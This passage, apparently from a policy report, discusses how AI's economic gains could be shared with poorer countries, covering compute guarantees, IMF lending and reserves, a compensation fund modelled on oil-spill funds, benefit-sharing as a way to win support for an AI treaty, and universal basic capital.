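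More specific promises can still fall short, as vaccine sharing shows. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had already bought most of the early supply. India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, then held back exports during its own wave of infections. COVAX eventually delivered nearly 2 billion doses and saved many lives, but many doses came too late for the worst waves.

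AI is easier to share in one respect, because a developer can copy a model at almost no cost. But running it for millions of people takes chips, which could be as scarce as vaccines were in 2021. A government can also cut off access overnight, as the June suspension of Anthropic's models showed. A useful guarantee would therefore reserve a stated amount of computing power at a stated price, and require a copy of the model to be kept in the recipient country for use if the supplier broke its promise. Developers would resist keeping a copy there because someone could steal it.

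Access to AI lets local companies produce more, which gives the government more to tax, but it does not directly replace lost tax revenue. It may also help those companies replace workers sooner.

### Emergency lending and compensation

An IMF loan suits a temporary loss, such as investors pulling out after an AI-led market crash. But a country that borrowed 9% of its output every year at 5% interest to replace lost tax revenue would owe more than 110% of its output after ten years.

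IMF members can also create reserves and share them out, as they did in August 2021 with $650 billion. This money came without conditions, and countries did not have to repay it. Each member received an amount that reflected its weight in the world economy, so low-income countries together got only about $21 billion. Issuing more reserves would need American support.

To cover losses from accidents, governments could copy the international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers. Companies that receive oil by sea pay in according to how much they receive, and the funds pay out when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. An AI fund could charge developers according to the computing power they use. It would need to be much larger, because the main oil fund pays less than $300 million per spill, while the two-day payments freeze in Poland, Thailand and Kenya described earlier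 would cost almost $2 billion.

### Benefit-sharing as a bargaining tool

Rich countries may agree to share the gains from AI because they need other countries to join a treaty to slow it. Such a treaty would be weaker if a developer could move to a country outside it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes benefit-sharing as a way to attract countries that are not at the frontier. It also cites Dennis and colleagues, who think frontier countries may like the idea because it could win their companies more customers.

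Suppose joining a treaty would cost a country 1% of its output a year in inspections and lost investment, and staying out would let it earn another 0.5% by hosting a developer that wanted to escape the rules. The treaty's members would have to offer the country benefits worth more than 1.5% of its output a year. They should spread the benefits over time, since a country that received everything at the start could then leave the treaty.

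This approach has worked before. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, until its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Both then joined, and eventually every country did.

Countries outside the race can also withhold something that others need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird-flu samples because it expected that it could not afford the vaccines foreign companies would make from them. The dispute led to a World Health Organization agreement in 2011, under which vaccine makers sign contracts promising a share of their production in a flu pandemic. No flu pandemic has tested those contracts yet. In talks on an AI treaty, such countries might withhold minerals, electricity, sites for data centres or permission for inspectors to look for hidden chips.

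Treaty members would need to be able to withdraw the benefits from a country that broke the rules. But if the United States alone could decide when to do so, recipient countries would become dependent on it for their new income. It would be safer to leave the decision to a body in which the recipients also vote.

### The bargaining power lost with work

Transfers might keep people fed without giving them any power. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on their taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. People who live on a dividend have nothing comparable to withhold. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than the economy. If a dividend began at 10% of output and grew by 3% a year while output grew by 10% a year, recipients would be 80% richer after 20 years, but the dividend would be only 2.7%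 of output.

Alaska, the model for Altman's fund, offers some evidence for this worry. In 2016 its governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. The dividend has remained a major issue in state elections, but foreign recipients of American money would have no vote in American elections.

One reply is to give people ownership instead of payments. Under universal basic capital, everyone would hold a share of the country's capital. Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell these holdings, because otherwise a few buyers would soon own most of them again. Voting shares would also give the public a say in what the companies do.

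Ownership protects a country less well when the assets are abroad. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine. Kenya's situation is very different from Russia's, but the freeze showed that the safety of a state's property in another country depends on relations between the two.

Countries also get bargaining power from votes, territory, natural resources and membership of treaties that others want to preserve. These may not fully make up for losing the bargaining power that comes from work, especially for a small country with few resources. Such a country has a stronger position while foreign companies still need its workers and customers, so it has good reason to negotiate shares, permits or access now and to write them into contracts that its own courts can enforce.
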